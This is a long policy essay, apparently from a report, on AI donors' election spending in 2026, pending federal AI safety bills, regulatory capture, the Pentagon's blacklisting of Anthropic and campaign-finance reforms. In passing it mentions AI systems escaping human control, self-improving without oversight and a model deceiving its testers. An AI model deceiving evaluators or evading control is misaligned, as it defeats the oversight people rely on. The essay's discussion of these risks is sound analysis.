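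The spending may have deterred legislators from introducing some AI bills, and this effect is the hardest to measure. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, called the pressure "terrifying", which is evidence that the fear exists. But even if fear kept some members quiet, others are still proposing AI rules, and the bills in Congress have become stronger since the industry started spending.

Safety-aligned donors also tried to shape the law, and not always toward stronger rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is today to block a dangerous model's release (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Bores, whose campaign had received $15 million in support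 from the network that Anthropic helps fund, also criticized the bill.

This bears on whether Anthropic wants rules that would burden it. In July the company had announced support for giving the government power to block dangerous models. By Hashim's account, the text it privately offered lawmakers did less than an existing bill. The FRONTIER Act already had Republican sponsors, which makes it less likely that Anthropic drafted a modest text because it thought only a modest bill could pass. On Hashim's reading of the draft, then, Anthropic tried to get a weaker federal law. There is no sign that it succeeded, because the bills that followed were stronger.

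### Three bills in early December

Three bills with the same basic structure were under consideration by December 4, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

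| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Status | Revised version released | Announced December 3 | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Order fixes or pause a model | Approve each advanced model before release | Set binding standards and block release |

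Trahan's revision would also make developers report near misses and would cover the danger of AI systems that improve themselves without human control. But Obernolte, the Republican who helped write the original, is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and let the Commerce Department's AI testing office limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities. Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

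Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, had received about $1.0 million in support from Public First's Republican arm during the election. This is the closest match between AI money and a position on a federal bill, and it is on the safety side. Critics would surely point to the money if a Republican who had received $1.0 million from Leading the Future were the main sponsor of an override. The support and the sponsorship are documented, but a causal link is only plausible. Public First chose candidates who already shared its aims, and Maloy's stated reasons were that companies should have to show they have done their homework and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

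Fairshake's attack on Katie Porter in 2024 probably helped Adam Schiff win his Senate seat, but he has since written a bill that would require a license for advanced AI models. The crypto donors were not thinking about AI when they attacked Porter, and donors cannot control everything a politician does after being elected.

### Will a strong law pass in 2027?

After the election, Hashim predicted that in the first few months of 2027 Congress would pass a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with tough standards and mandatory testing. He notes that Democrats and their independent allies will hold 56 Senate seats, so they need only four Republicans to reach 60 votes. He also expects Republicans to defy Trump more often after such a defeat, AI companies to tone down their opposition, and members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less.

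The first of these reasons is the strongest. The claim about fear is an opinion, though a reasonable one, and Leading the Future still has money for 2028. Fear may also matter less than Hashim suggests. All but one senator voted against the industry's main demand before the super PAC existed, and the bills grew stronger while it was most active.

President Trump is the biggest reason for doubt. He told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). He can veto whatever Congress passes, as Revell (2026) noted the day after the election in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 260 House seats and 56 in the Senate, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans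 and 11 Republican senators. So far, only one Republican is sponsoring any of the three bills.

Trump's actions have been less consistent than that statement. Hashim and colleagues write that a licensing system like the one in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what his administration already does with new models. His AI task force has also told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. He might sign a bill putting these practices into law, particularly if AI companies asked him to. They might do that in exchange for an override of state laws, a demand dropped from the new bills.

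Democrats also have to agree among themselves. They have three bills and two rival sets of donors, and *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* (Janssen, 2026) raised the possibility in September that the money would split them. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill before the new Congress arrives in January. One possibility was a proposal from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, but it seemed a long way from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

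Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, it might not change much for some time. The commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model, but most other duties would begin only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, those duties would begin in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

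## When donors finance the overseers of their own industry

Donors who want light AI rules had little to show for their money in Congress by December 2026. But critics worry less about any one bill than about the arrangement itself, in which people who own AI companies help choose the politicians who will regulate them. The Campaign Legal Center argues that when an industry's biggest companies dominate the debate about their own regulation, they drown out everyone else and tend to get the policies they paid for. The argument has four steps:

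1. A few people hold large stakes in the companies that the government is deciding how to regulate.
2. The officials who make the rules need these people's money, or fear it.
3. The officials change what they do because of it.
4. The public therefore gets rules that it would not choose.

The claim about ownership is true, and some officials fear donors' money. It is much harder to establish what those officials do differently as a result and what the public loses.

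### What counts as regulatory capture

Critics often call the result regulatory capture. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, uses the term in its usual sense, in which regulators advance the interests of the industry they oversee, or of another special interest, instead of the public's. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's much broader definition, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a children's charity that wins a safety rule has also engaged in capture, so the narrower meaning is more useful.

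Bribery is a deal in which an official acts in return for payment. Capture needs no deal, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that it need not be corrupt. Regulators who constantly hear from one industry may come to see problems as it does. Capture also differs from lobbying because it is an outcome, while lobbying is the activity of asking officials for something, which can fail or can serve the public.

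Honest persuasion is the hardest kind of influence to tell apart from capture. An official has been honestly persuaded if the same argument would have convinced them coming from someone with no money to spend. In 2024, for example, Scott Wiener narrowed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, after receiving a letter about it from Anthropic. He may have found the company's points convincing, wanted less opposition from the industry, or both.

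*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone alleging it should say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and that the industry's efforts plausibly caused much of that shift. Among the AI laws, New York's RAISE Act comes closest to meeting this standard. Companies lobbied for weaker duties and got them, but people disagree about whether the public needed the stronger version, and Governor Hochul had reasons besides the lobbying to match California's law.

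### What may make AI different

*Law Proofing the Future* identifies three conditions that each make regulatory capture more likely: rapid innovation, a gap in knowledge between companies and regulators, and wealth concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Officials who know they lack expertise consult experts, most of whom work for AI companies or own shares in them. A legislator who wants to define a dangerous model needs to know what current models can do in testing, and the developers often know this months before anyone else. Legislators have to ask for this information repeatedly because the models keep changing.

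Concentrated ownership also affects who has a financial reason to spend on politics. The Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September 2026. If a rule lowered the value of such a company by 2%, or $20 billion, someone who owned 1% of it would lose $200 million. Spending $25 million to stop the rule would make financial sense for that owner if it cut the chance of the rule passing by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the rule also saved the public $20 billion, that would come to about $74 for each of some 270 million adults, far too little to justify any of them spending millions to support it.

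The same logic applies to oil and drug companies, which the Center names as the AI industry's predecessors, but AI fortunes have grown faster. By the Center's figures, the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and by some measures had already passed $100 billion in 2026. The amount owners can afford to spend is growing much faster than Congress is writing rules.

The other possible difference is that some harms from AI may be permanent. When weak oversight of banks leads to a crash, lawmakers can tighten the rules afterward. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped human control, better rules would come too late, so a few years of captured regulation could do more damage than in other industries. Supporters of light regulation similarly argue that a country delayed by rules could fall behind China in AI and might not catch up. Both harms are uncertain,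 and neither side has a past case that shows how likely the harm it fears is.

Groups other than AI companies might also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all have an interest in slowing down a technology that threatens their work. The paper argues against a central government regulator, but its warning doesn't depend on that conclusion. For example, a rule that stopped AI systems from giving cheap legal help could protect lawyers more than it protects clients.

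### Who needs the money, and who fears it

Donors can give money directly to the campaigns of presidential candidates and members of Congress, but a regulator's staff don't run for office. All three federal bills under discussion in December 2026 would give the new powers to the Commerce Department. Donors would have to influence its officials through the president, who appoints the department's leaders, or through Congress, which sets its budget.

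Companies can also gain influence over an agency through jobs, without making a donation. David Sacks kept his position at his venture capital firm while he shaped the White House's AI policy. Anthropic hired several officials from the Biden administration, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute. A regulator who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentions a job.

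Technology companies also lobby between elections. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet spent a combined $50.9 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to figures from the reform group Issue One reported by Michigan Public. Michael Beckel, who works on money in politics at Issue One, thinks election spending helps determine "who is at the table" when legislators write a bill. This fits the evidence on access better than the stronger claim that donors buy votes.

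Some legislators do fear the money, but there is little proof that they acted on that fear. Matt Sledge, who covered the spending for The Intercept, suggested in *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that donors may want only a few allies in Congress, because a few members can be enough to stop regulation. That strategy makes sense for donors who want no new law, but it works less well for Leading the Future, which needs Congress to pass one.

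### Whose preferences predict policy?

The claim that the public gets rules it would not choose is part of a larger dispute about American democracy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each change, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income range and at the 90th percentile, and recorded where the main interest groups stood. They checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

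Gilens and Page found that the preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. When they put all three groups in one statistical model, the estimated effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the effect was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Many journalists reported that the United States was an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page had not used for their result.

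Bashir (2015) argues that the method could not support so strong a conclusion. The preferences of the middle and the affluent had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after correcting for survey error, and when two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to estimate which one the government is following. Bashir simulated data in which average citizens had a little more than half the influence of the affluent. In more than 20% of trials, the method still estimated average citizens' influence at almost zero. Gilens and Page published a reply that disputed this simulation.

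Bashir's other findings don't depend on it. When middle-income and affluent people disagreed, each group got its way about equally often. When at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of affluent people wanted one. The full model explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

The political scientist Peter Enns made a related criticism in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. He showed that middle-income and affluent people may support a policy to different degrees but still rank policies in much the same order. If the government adopts the policies ranked near the top, the outcome is about the same whichever group it follows.

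In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) criticized studies that keep only the policies on which income groups differ. This choice can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when a researcher combines the parts. The invented numbers below show how this could happen.

| Type of policy | Support in the middle | Share adopted |
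|---|---|---|
| The rich like it more | 30% | 40% |
| The rich like it more | 50% | 60% |
| The middle likes it more | 50% | 20% |
| The middle likes it more | 70% | 40% |

Within each type, policies with 20 points more support have an adoption rate 20 points higher. When the types are combined, policies with 30%, 50% and 70% support all have an average adoption rate of 40%, so the middle's support seems not to matter. But the example doesn't prove that the middle has influence either. Among the policies that the rich like more, support from the rich could be rising along with the middle's, and officials could be following either group. Enns's criticism applies most directly to Gilens's 2005 study, since the 2014 model used all 1,779 questions.

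This research is weak evidence about billionaires. Someone at the 90th percentile of income is a well-paid professional, and surveys reach too few of the very rich to measure their views separately. The surveys also asked about proposals the public had heard of, but few voters have an opinion on who should audit an AI developer, so it is hard to show that a rule on the subject goes against what the public wants.

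In the data, policy change usually fails even when most people want it. This hinders both people who want federal safety duties for AI and donors who want to override the states, because both need Congress to pass a bill.

### The replies

The most principled reply is that spending on elections is a form of speech. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court also held that the government may not limit some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder. Politicians would have to set any limit, so they would be deciding how much their critics could spend on attacking them. That is a good reason to be wary of limits, but the spending could be a constitutional right and still distort AI policy. The reply is also weaker for advertisements that never mention AI, because they give voters no argument about it.

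A second reply is that voters can punish candidates for the association, as some did in 2026. Senator Darline Graham's opponent made an issue of her support for data centers and won. By October, according to Sledge, candidates were competing to look like the one who favored AI safety and regulation. This is the best evidence against the argument, because a donor's help is worth little if it loses the candidate more votes than it wins. But voters can punish only what they notice, and they are much less likely to notice a clause defining which incidents a developer must report than a data center. Most AI money also went into primaries for safe seats, where far fewer people were watching.

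Some donors may also know the risks best. Congress should hear from an engineer who has seen a model deceive its testers, but the engineer can testify at a hearing or write a letter without donating. A donation adds no evidence, and it can move the donor ahead of equally expert people who gave nothing. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices were much more willing to offer meetings with senior officials when they knew the visitors were donors.

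Some unions and other industries that spend on elections have the same conflict of interest. Public employees' unions, for example, help elect the officials who set their members' pay. A critic of AI money who accepts the unions' spending needs to explain the difference. One possible difference is that a union pools small sums from many members who can vote out their leaders, while three households supplied most of Leading the Future's money. Candidates and committees had raised more than $16 billion by late October 2026, according to The Intercept, so the $180 million that the Campaign Legal Center attributes to AI donors is only about 1% of the total. That share understates AI donors' influence on AI bills, because hardly anyone else was spending on that subject.

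### Do rival donors protect the public?

Rich donors oppose each other on AI, which might protect the public without any new law. A legislator who fears one donor network can hope for help from the other, as Alex Bores got in New York. Each side also has a reason to expose the other's funding and weak arguments. Courts rely on a similar idea when two self-interested parties argue before a neutral judge.

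The comparison with a court works only if the two sides argue about the question the judge must decide. In 2026 the super PAC networks mostly ran advertisements about Trump, immigration or the cost of living, so voters heard very little about the dispute over AI rules. The researcher Molly White said in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The industry did supply much of the money for both sides, but her description overstates the two companies' roles, since OpenAI itself gave nothing to the super PACs and people at several AI companies funded the safety side.

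Neither network has a reason to attack a rule that suits its own donors. For example, limits on training a model with a rival's output would help both OpenAI and Anthropic but hurt smaller developers and their customers. Neither network made job losses, copyright or the power bills of data centers its main issue. Both accept that private companies will keep building more powerful systems, but they disagree about what duties those companies should have.

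The rivalry hasn't kept other ideas out of politics, however. Towns voted on data center bans without help from either network. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Micah Lasher won his New York primary while supporting a data center moratorium. Newer groups such as Guardrails Alliance raise the issues that the two networks leave out. The rivalry probably limits debate most on technical legislation, where the people who understand the draft mostly work for one company or another.

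### When the government presses the companies

Officials can also have power over donors. Trump threatened Musk's contracts when the two men fell out, and in 2026 his administration went much further against Anthropic.

Anthropic's contracts barred using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court record. Anthropic refused on February 26.

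Hegseth then wrote that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, according to Venable's *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). On March 3, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was the first American company to receive that designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, and the company sued in two federal courts.

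Courts disagreed over the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled one designation unlawful, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a threat. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation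 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The government can reasonably argue that a military should not depend on a supplier who can veto lawful operations, and any customer may stop buying. But telling other companies to cut ties with that supplier is a much heavier penalty than canceling a contract. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

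In a memo to staff that leaked in March, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because "we haven't donated to Trump (while OpenAI/Greg have donated a lot)", as The Decoder reported. He was referring to Greg Brockman's gift to Trump's super PAC. The administration had just announced a deal with OpenAI. Amodei apologized for the memo within about a week (Fortune, 2026).

His explanation is plausible but unsupported. Anthropic had refused the contract terms, which is enough to explain why it lost the work. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized it, and her explanation did not depend on donations. There is also no evidence that Anthropic's $20 million gift to the safety side provoked the designation. The company announced the gift on February 12, after the dispute had begun.

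Still, the head of a leading AI company believed that a donation would have helped, and others in the industry may have drawn the same conclusion. When officials can do this much damage to a company, it may donate partly to protect itself from them. The public could also lose, because a developer that fears for its contracts may drop limits on dangerous uses or stop criticizing the government. Critics would miss this harm if they looked only for companies controlling officials.

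### The same test for safety-aligned donors

The four-step argument also applies to donors who want stronger rules. Amodei and the Anthropic employees who gave to Public First's super PACs have large financial interests in how the government regulates AI. Politicians have reason to want the network's money, since it spent heavily to help Bores. Some also have reason to fear the safety side, because Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spend to defeat candidates.

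Representative Celeste Maloy sponsored the strictest of the federal bills after Public First had supported her, but the donors probably picked someone who already agreed with them, as with Leading the Future's candidates.

The donors differ mainly in what they ask for. An AI investor who donates in support of lighter rules would profit if they passed, so the conflict of interest is obvious. A developer that donates in support of duties on itself may gain or lose, depending on how much the duties hurt its rivals. Anthropic's critics say it expects to gain, and the weaker federal bill it circulated privately gives their claim some support.

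Nobody can apply the test to most of the network's money, because its nonprofit does not name its donors. They may own anything from no stake in an AI company to a large one. Leading the Future's largest donors have an obvious conflict of interest, but the public knows who they are.

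## Proposals to limit or expose the money

The people who gave the most to influence AI policy usually gave openly. Elon Musk, the Brockmans, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz all appear in FEC reports, so a rule that only revealed donors would not have stopped any of them. The Campaign Legal Center still recommends stronger disclosure and rules that keep outside spending truly independent of candidates, but it thinks a real solution requires overturning the legal framework that allows unlimited spending.

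The table shows what each of the main proposals would do about a rich person who simply buys election advertising in their own name.

| Proposal | Money or route it would affect | One person who buys advertising openly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller and faster disclosure | Nonprofits, shell companies, late gifts | No limit |
| Stricter coordination rules | Super PACs that do a campaign's work | Limited only if they work with the campaign |
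| Cap on gifts to super PACs | Pooled money | No limit |
| Public matching funds | Candidates' need for large donors | No limit, but opponents have more money |
| Redefining corporate powers | Companies and nonprofits | No limit |
| Constitutional amendment | All election spending | Limits possible if lawmakers then pass them |
| Contractor ban extended to owners | Gifts from people whose companies sell to the government | Probably no limit |
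| Recusal and divestment | Government posts for industry figures | No limit |
| Candidates' pledges | Gifts to campaigns | No limit, unless rivals make a pact |

### Naming donors fully and sooner

The best-known disclosure proposal in Congress is the DISCLOSE Act, which members have introduced in various forms since 2010. It would require any group that spends more than $10,000 on elections to name everyone who gave it at least $10,000, even if the money passed through other groups first. In 2022 it got 49 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

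The bill would affect Public First more than Leading the Future, because Public First's nonprofit supplied most of its super PACs' money without naming the donors. Recent versions exempt donors who prohibit a group from spending their money on elections, so Anthropic could have chosen to stay anonymous.

Arizona voters approved a donor disclosure law in 2022 with 72% of the vote. Groups that spend more than $50,000 on a statewide campaign must report the original source of contributions above $5,000. Opponents have challenged the law in court, arguing that it exposes donors to harassment. They have some support from a 2021 Supreme Court decision that struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state their major donors' names. But the Court has been much more willing to uphold disclosure rules for elections.

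If super PACs had to report large gifts within 48 hours, as candidates do just before an election, Musk's $75 million gift to the Senate Leadership Fund on September 9 would have been public by September 11 instead of mid-October. Lead Left PAC, which spent over $2.4 million on Democratic primaries, arranged its reporting to keep its donors secret until after the votes. The Campaign Legal Center says this is legal, and cites media reports that Republican groups may have been behind the PAC.

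Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months* asks Congress to make political advertisers name their donors before Election Day and to apply television advertising rules to digital ads. The second change would close a large gap. According to the Brennan Center, undisclosed groups have spent at least $4.3 billion on federal elections since 2010, a total that leaves out many kinds of online spending.

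Disclosure works only if somebody acts on it. Move to Amend, which wants a constitutional amendment, calls disclosure necessary but insufficient in *The New Political Kingmakers*. Musk's 2026 donations support that view, since he kept giving despite detailed press coverage.

### Can the FEC enforce the rules?

The FEC could not penalize anyone during the 2026 campaign. It needs four of its six commissioners to hold hearings, write rules or enforce the law, according to the Congressional Research Service, and it fell below four in spring 2025. The Justice Department can still prosecute crimes.

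Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee did not approve them until December 1, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On December 7 the FEC still had only two commissioners, both Democrats. The full Senate planned to vote that evening and seemed likely to confirm the nominees (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

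FEC staff published the AI committees' reports, but the commission could not rule on complaints about them. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint of May 5, 2026 about Leading the Future's Delaware companies joined a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which are close to the five-year deadline for civil penalties. The payments to the Delaware companies began in late 2025, so the FEC has until about late 2030 to act on them. Federal law lets a complainant sue the FEC if it has not acted within 120 days, a period that ended in early September for the Center's complaint.

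A quorum may not change much. Enforcement takes four votes, so a commission with two Democrats and two Republicans can act only when all four agree. Woodson was a lawyer on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) brief against Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs. The brief doesn't show his view of shell companies, but he is unlikely to favor a broad reading of spending rules. The agency has also lost many experienced staff.

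Even an active FEC could enforce only the rules that exist. Most of the spending by technology billionaires was legal.

### Separating super PACs from campaigns

The Campaign Legal Center's second recommendation concerns coordination between super PACs and candidates. JD Vance of Ohio benefited from campaign material that his super PAC posted on a public web page, and Musk's America PAC was allowed to plan its canvassing with the Trump campaign. A stricter rule could treat both activities as coordination and count their cost as a contribution to the candidate. In 2022, Philadelphia's ethics board barred candidates from posting online instructions for outside groups.

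The Supreme Court left room for a tighter rule on coordination in *NRSC v. FEC*, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out, but reversing the FEC's 2024 opinion on canvassing would take four commissioners' votes or an act of Congress. A tighter rule would not affect Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores, which did not depend on coordinating with a candidate.

### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

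In November 2024, Maine voters approved a limit of $5,000 a year on what anyone may give a political committee for independent spending on state and local candidates. Committees may not spend contributions above the limit on those races, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. The law does not apply to congressional races.

Andreessen, Horowitz and the two Brockmans gave Leading the Future a total of $75 million. Under a federal rule like Maine's, with a $5,000 cap, the four could have given it a total of $20,000 a year. The cap would also have stopped Public First's nonprofit from sending $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Donors could try to get around the cap by giving to many committees, unless the law treated linked committees as one.

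Two Maine political committees sued, and in July 2025 a federal magistrate judge blocked the law as unconstitutional. The state appealed, as did Equal Citizens, a nonprofit founded by Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, who promoted the measure to bring this question to the Supreme Court. The federal appeals court in Boston heard the case in July 2026 and was expected to rule in November or December, according to NOTUS's *Maine Makes Its Legal Case for Kneecapping Super PACs*.

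Lessig distinguishes giving, which the law may generally limit, from independent spending, which it may not. The law forbids an independent group to cooperate with a candidate, so the two can't make a deal. A donor to that group faces no such barrier and could promise a senator a $5 million gift to a friendly super PAC in exchange for a vote. Lessig therefore thinks the 2010 appeals court ruling that created super PACs does not follow from *Citizens United* (Davis 2026, *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine's ongoing legal battle*).

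The best evidence that donations to independent political groups can corrupt officials comes from Ohio. Larry Householder, the speaker of the state House, took about $60 million from an electric utility and its affiliates through a nonprofit, and helped pass a law to bail out the utility's nuclear plants. A jury convicted him in 2023. But Householder controlled the nonprofit, so it was not independent in the way the courts assume such groups are.

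Charles Miller of the Institute for Free Speech, who represents the committees, argues that people have a right to pool their money for political speech, and that the government has no legitimate interest in limiting gifts to groups that only spend independently. After *NRSC v. FEC* he told the appeals court the case was over, because Justice Kavanaugh had written that outside groups have a right "to receive and spend unlimited money". Lessig replied that the ruling was about spending limits. Lessig is right that the Court did not have to decide whether super PAC gifts can be capped, but Kavanaugh's sentence strongly suggests how the majority would vote.

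If the appeals court in Boston upholds the cap, its ruling would contradict those of six other federal appeals courts and make a Supreme Court hearing much more likely. Even if the Supreme Court also upheld the cap, the richest donors could still buy advertising on their own. The cap would therefore restrict donors who can afford to give $500,000 but not to run their own political operation more than it would restrict Musk, who could easily pay for one.

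### Matching small donations

Public matching gives candidates another source of money. New York State matches small gifts from residents of a legislative candidate's district at a rate of 12 to 1 for the first $50, 9 to 1 for the next $100 and 8 to 1 for the next $100. A $250 gift therefore brings in $2,300 of public funds, for a total of $2,550.

Massoglia called the program's debut in the 2024 legislative elections successful, and candidates for governor could use it for the first time in 2026. But the program gives an Assembly candidate at most $175,000 in public money per election. Interest groups spent $9.2 million on one California Assembly race in 2026, about 50 times that limit.

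New York City has a separate program, and its 2025 mayoral primary is a better test of public financing against a billionaire's money. The city matched the first $250 of each resident's gift 8 to 1. A super PAC supporting former governor Andrew Cuomo spent more than $20 million, including over $8 million from Michael Bloomberg. Zohran Mamdani, a little-known Assembly member, raised as much as the program allowed him to spend, about $8 million, and won. The result shows that a candidate with public money can compete when outspent by a wide margin, but it doesn't prove that matching funds beat super PACs, because Cuomo had resigned as governor over sexual harassment allegations.

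Public funding needs regular increases to stay useful. The Nation (2025) reported that by December 2025, no candidate for governor of Maine had pledged to use the state's public financing. Congressional candidates have no such program. A 2021 bill to match donations to them 6 to 1 passed the House but not the Senate.

### Montana and the powers of corporations

States create corporations and decide what powers they have. Campaigners in Montana, led by the former state campaign regulator Jeff Mangan, want to use that authority to get around *Citizens United*. Under their proposal, the state would stop granting corporations the power to spend on elections. The change would also cover companies from other states that do business in Montana.

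The plan would apply to Meta's state committees, gifts from companies such as Coinbase and Ripple, and many nonprofits, which are also corporations. It would not restrict what technology billionaires spend from their own fortunes. Meta could not legally spend its $45 million for state races in Montana, but Mark Zuckerberg could spend the same amount himself.

Supporters say a state can decline to grant a power without banning speech. Courts may well decide the effect is the same, since the Supreme Court does not usually let a state make people give up a constitutional right in return for a legal benefit. In 2012 the Court also struck down Montana's century-old ban on corporate election spending without hearing arguments. The first version of Montana's new plan failed the state's legal review, and its backers rewrote it. No state has yet held an election under such a law.

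### A constitutional amendment

A constitutional amendment is the only proposal here that would let lawmakers limit what one person spends openly and alone. American Promise promotes the For Our Freedom Amendment, which would return decisions about election money to voters and their representatives. Congress or the states would still have to pass the limits.

A constitutional amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and then ratification by 38 states, so 13 states can block one. More than 20 states have asked Congress for an amendment on election money, but the last Senate vote on one, in 2014, got 54 votes, and passage would have required 67.

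Opponents of these proposals disagree with their aim and also doubt their chances of success. David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, told ABC News that AI money was going into persuading voters rather than bribes, and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well". However, most of the advertisements didn't discuss AI. A better objection is that a low limit would protect incumbents. New York's Bores, for example, was little known until rich people on both sides started spending.

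### Rules for officials and contractors

Some measures deal with conflicts of interest in government rather than elections. Federal law already bars executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the White House can grant waivers, as it did for David Sacks. Congress could forbid waivers for anyone who makes AI policy, which would force them to sell their AI holdings or stay out of decisions that affect those holdings.

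Selling shares need not be ruinous, because officials who sell to comply with ethics rules can postpone the capital gains tax, as Henry Paulson did when he sold almost $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares to become Treasury secretary in 2006. A requirement to sell might keep out some experts whose wealth is in startup shares that they can't easily sell. It would also not cover donors who never take a government job, like the Brockmans, or members of Congress, who may vote on bills that affect companies they own shares in.

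The FEC has enforced the existing ban on gifts by government contractors, fining a Massachusetts construction company $34,000 in 2017 over gifts of $200,000 to a super PAC. But the ban doesn't cover a company's owners, so Musk can give to America PAC even though SpaceX can't.

Connecticut goes further and bars the main owners and senior executives of state contractors from giving to state candidates. A federal appeals court upheld that ban in 2010. A similar federal rule covering super PACs would have stopped Musk's gifts, and those of Greg Brockman and Dario Amodei while their companies held Pentagon contracts. It could also protect companies, since officials can't press a contractor's owner for a gift the law forbids. But courts would probably not let Congress ban an owner's own independent advertising.

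### Pledges to refuse the money

Candidates can refuse contributions without a new law. No Big Tech Money asks them to turn down those above $200 from the corporate committees, named executives and lobbyists of companies such as Apple, Alphabet and Amazon. In March 2026 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called on politicians, especially Democrats, to refuse AI money, according to the aggregator Political Bytes (2026).

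Democrats who take money from corporate PACs do "significantly worse" against Republicans than those who refuse it, according to an analysis by the progressive think tank Data for Progress cited in NOTUS's *The Struggle of Being a No-Corporate-PAC-Money Democrat* (2026). The finding does not cover super PACs. Refusing the money also has a drawback: one House Democrat told NOTUS that whether they attend committee sessions now depends on their meetings with individual donors. A pledge against corporate PAC gifts, which are capped at $5,000 per election, can therefore make a candidate spend more time with rich people.

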